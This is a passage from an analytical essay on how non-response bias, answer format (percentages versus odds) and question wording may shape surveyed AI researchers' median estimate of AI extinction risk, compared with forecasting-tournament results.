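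Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in reply to lilly. He thought it implausible that opinions about risk would change response rates threefold in a survey presented as being about progress in AI, and he would have been surprised by a twofold difference. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of at most about 1.5, and he expected any effect of opinion to be about as large. With an effect of that size, if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, the true share might be 30% or 50%. Christiano said he had little evidence for this estimate. It is reasonable given the vague invitation, but demographic gaps are an imperfect guide to how strongly opinions affect participation.

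### An audience that chose the topic

The Harvard event survey, whose median answer was in the 40–60% range, shows roughly what strong selection looks like. About 180 people attended the March 2026 event, a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 who completed questionnaires both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their mean estimate of the probability of an extinction-level outcome was 50.5%. About 47% said they already had "a great deal" of exposure to the arguments or were at "expert level".

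Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book, ran the study. They warn that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title and that many in the audience did not complete both questionnaires. They also instructed respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised the answers. The surveys also differed in population, answer format and date, so the tenfold gap from the authors' 5% can't measure self-selection alone.

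The author surveys look very different. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" effect below 5%, and few had a particular interest in the subject. This contrast makes it hard to believe that the surveys mainly attracted people who were already alarmed. But it doesn't help detect a smaller bias, because the sample would still look quite ordinary if worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as others.

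### What non-response does to the selection explanation

If worried researchers were more likely to answer, $F$ would be lower than the surveys suggest, which would support the weak version of the selection explanation. The surveys' 5% was already an upper bound on $F$, and a modest response bias would put the field's median further below the tournament experts' first-stage 6%. But the bias could be close to zero, and the under-representation of researchers in Asia has the opposite effect, so possible response bias makes the weak version somewhat more plausible but doesn't prove it.

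The strong version needs $F$ to be near 0.5%. Non-response alone is very unlikely to account for a figure that low, since even a fall to 1% would take a threefold difference in response rates. It could do more in combination with the broad wording of the questions. If response bias has inflated the median from 1%, the strong version would still hold if literal extinction made up half of the authors' estimate, instead of a tenth. The strong version could therefore be true without any single enormous error, if two fairly large errors both raised the estimate.

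## Whether question wording and number format produced the 5% figure

Even a representative sample of authors would give a misleading value for $F$ if people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Most people rarely have to put a number on a very unlikely event, and their answers can be odd. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely human extinction from AI was, she said she had to be an optimist and then suggested about 15%.

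A framing effect occurs when a question's wording or answer format changes people's answers. The best-known example for extinction risk comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament.

### The experiment with odds

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to estimate extinction risks as percentages. It then showed the same group about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents estimated each extinction risk by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

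| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. With the second method, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was a third of the probability that a random newborn becomes president.

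The Forecasting Research Institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so the experiment can't show which of them changed the answers. Readers disagreed about this in the discussion under the institute's announcement. One argued that the format was responsible, because the percentages people see in daily life are mostly between 5% and 95%, while odds remind them of lotteries, so a 0.1% chance feels low and a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes a similar pattern, in which people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". But that research is about how people read a number, and the format may have a different effect when they choose one.

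Another reader suspected that the examples had affected the estimates and proposed testing this by showing different examples to two groups. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

Karger told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that in a simpler follow-up the institute removed the least likely examples, and several people just chose the lowest number left on the list. These people may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. If so, 1 in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2% is.

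Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. Karger stressed that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. The forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on the question, and results from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events.

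### Grace's replies

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace responds to the experiment by arguing that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. Grace finds it hard to see how they would get to 5. An earlier US poll by Rethink Priorities (2024) fits this argument. The most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, the answer we would expect from people who meant "very unlikely", but the median was around 15%.

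The experiment on the public seems to contradict Grace, because the median for extinction from any cause started at exactly 5% and still fell sharply. But the median could have fallen just as far if almost everyone below 5% had moved to tiny odds and almost everyone above it had kept their answers. Since the same people answered both times, their individual answers could show whether those who first said 5% or more changed their minds.

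Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. Many authors gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were confused attempts to express a minuscule risk. This argument defends the survey's mean well, but its median less well. In 2023, 38% of authors gave an "extremely bad" long-run effect at least 10%, and another 20% gave it between 5% and 10%. If roughly a quarter answered below 1%, about 17% answered from 1% up to 5%. The median would fall below 1% if all of the 17% and two fifths of the 20% really meant less than 1%, even with every answer of 10% or above taken literally. The mean would then drop only from 9% to about 8%.

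The median therefore depends heavily on what people who answered near 5% had in mind. If they all meant the number they entered, the median stays at 5%, no matter how small a risk the people who entered 0 or 1 had in mind.

Grace also argues that if comparisons with rare events reliably lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have met some of those comparisons and given lower numbers. Their median for an extinction-level outcome was 9%, compared with 5% for all respondents. This makes it less likely that the 5% is just a mistake by people who hadn't thought much about the subject. However, worried people have more reason to think about AI risk in the first place. People who follow the debate also mostly hear estimates in percentages, so more thought might not remove the effect of the format.

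Grace is right that the fall in the public's estimates is a single, surprising result, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. But the similar answers to the survey's four extinction questions don't rule out a format effect, because none of the questions asked for odds. Grace and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to doubt the accuracy of such forecasts.

In 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the odds method on superforecasters or experts, and no test on either group appears to have been published since. AI Impacts already gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen authors, so it could easily add a version answered in odds.

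### How format affects the selection question

The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered in the same format. If that format inflated everyone's estimates by the same factor, the ratio between the groups would be unaffected. Write $a_T$ and $a_S$ for the factors by which it inflated the experts' and superforecasters' medians, and $T^*$ and $S^*$ for the medians without inflation. Then

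$$\frac{T}{S} = \frac{a_T}{a_S} \times \frac{T^*}{S^*}.$$

At the private first stage, the experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' ($T/S = 12$). Format could explain that whole ratio only if it had inflated the experts' median 12 times as much as the superforecasters'.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous, and gave an example in which asking for odds lowers the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Applied to the final medians, this would give about 4 in a million for the superforecasters and 3 in a million for the experts, closing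 the gap between them.

The tournament's short-range forecasts make such a large effect less plausible. For extinction from AI by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, so both groups were willing to give very small percentages when they thought the risk was very small.

The format may have affected the surveyed authors more than the tournament's experts. The authors answered a one-sentence question in a short questionnaire, while the experts had months to think and about three pages of definitions. If the format inflated the authors' answers more than the experts', the survey overstates $F$, which favours the weak version of the selection explanation.

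The strong version needs $F$ to be near 0.5%, so the authors' 5% would have to be inflated ten times as much as the experts' 6%. If literal extinction makes up half of the authors' estimate, a factor of five is enough. Either factor is far smaller than the 600,000-fold fall among the public. AI researchers work with probabilities far more than most college graduates do, so a change of format might hardly move their answers, but nobody has measured its effect on them. Format therefore threatens the benchmark more than non-response does, because non-response bias would have to be very strong to have a similar effect.

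### What the authors had in mind

Respondents could also have read the phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in different ways, because it gives one example without specifying what else counts. Grace came to find it ambiguous and added the direct questions in 2022. The median answers to those questions were at least as high, which suggests that respondents had not been counting ordinary disasters as "extremely bad."

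The direct questions are also ambiguous, because they combine extinction with severe disempowerment. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Grace acknowledges that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. Respondents may also picture different causes for the two outcomes, such as an engineered plague for extinction and a slow, irreversible handover of decisions for disempowerment.

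AI Impacts doesn't report how many written comments mention outcomes other than extinction, so readers can't tell from the comments whether literal extinction makes up half of the 5% or a tenth.

Two critics quoted by Scientific American object to the framing more broadly. Dietterich argues that when respondents are told to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. Van Erven complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The loss-of-control question names a cause, though a vague one, and it drew slightly higher answers than the general question. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so naming the cause may have raised the answers. But the four-point difference in the share of respondents giving at least 10% is less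 than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Asking researchers what worries them

O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask respondents for probabilities. For their survey at University College London, they collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language, all posted to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team chose 99,516 of them at random and emailed them in the summer of 2024, with two reminders and no payment. This population is wider than the one AI Impacts surveyed because it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

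The team reports a 7.6% response rate, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The final dataset has 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited, which matches the 4% that Grace quotes.

Respondents chose possible benefits and harms from lists, rated their agreement with statements, and answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

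Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation that the 3% figure is incomplete because a somewhat larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with the 3% category, these would make up only 8.4% of answers even if no answer fell into more than one category.

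When an open question asks people for a single worry, their answers show which concern comes to mind first, not how likely they think the others are. Nearly 90% of respondents did not mention malicious use, but that doesn't mean they consider it improbable. People also don't rank their worries by probability times harm. An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is around 1 in 100, yet few would mention it if asked what worried them most about the future. Similarly, a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance without naming it as their main worry.

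The low figure is weak evidence against reading the 5% as a firm conviction. A 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of hundreds of millions of lives, and we might expect people who were sure of that number to mention it more often. The 5% median among authors who had barely considered the subject is also evidence against this reading. The AI Impacts survey illustrated "very little" thought with "I can't remember thinking about this", so many of these authors must have come up with a number on the spot, and such estimates are especially likely to depend on the format.

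O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides the field's diversity and uncertainty, and prevents people from describing risks in their own terms. Dietterich similarly objects that most respondents to such surveys are not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the estimates are rough but thinks they are worth collecting, partly because people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried, and partly because every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess about the future.

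The point about expertise is strong, since publishing a machine-learning paper doesn't teach anyone to forecast the next century. The complaint about hidden diversity of opinion applies more to headlines about the median than to the survey, whose published answers range from 0% to well above 50%. A question that lets respondents give only one worry also hides a good deal of that diversity.

We can still ask whether the tournament's experts gave higher probabilities than their colleagues would have, even if all the probabilities are poor forecasts. Someone who rejects all such probabilities would also have to reject the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, and would then have no gap to attribute to selection.
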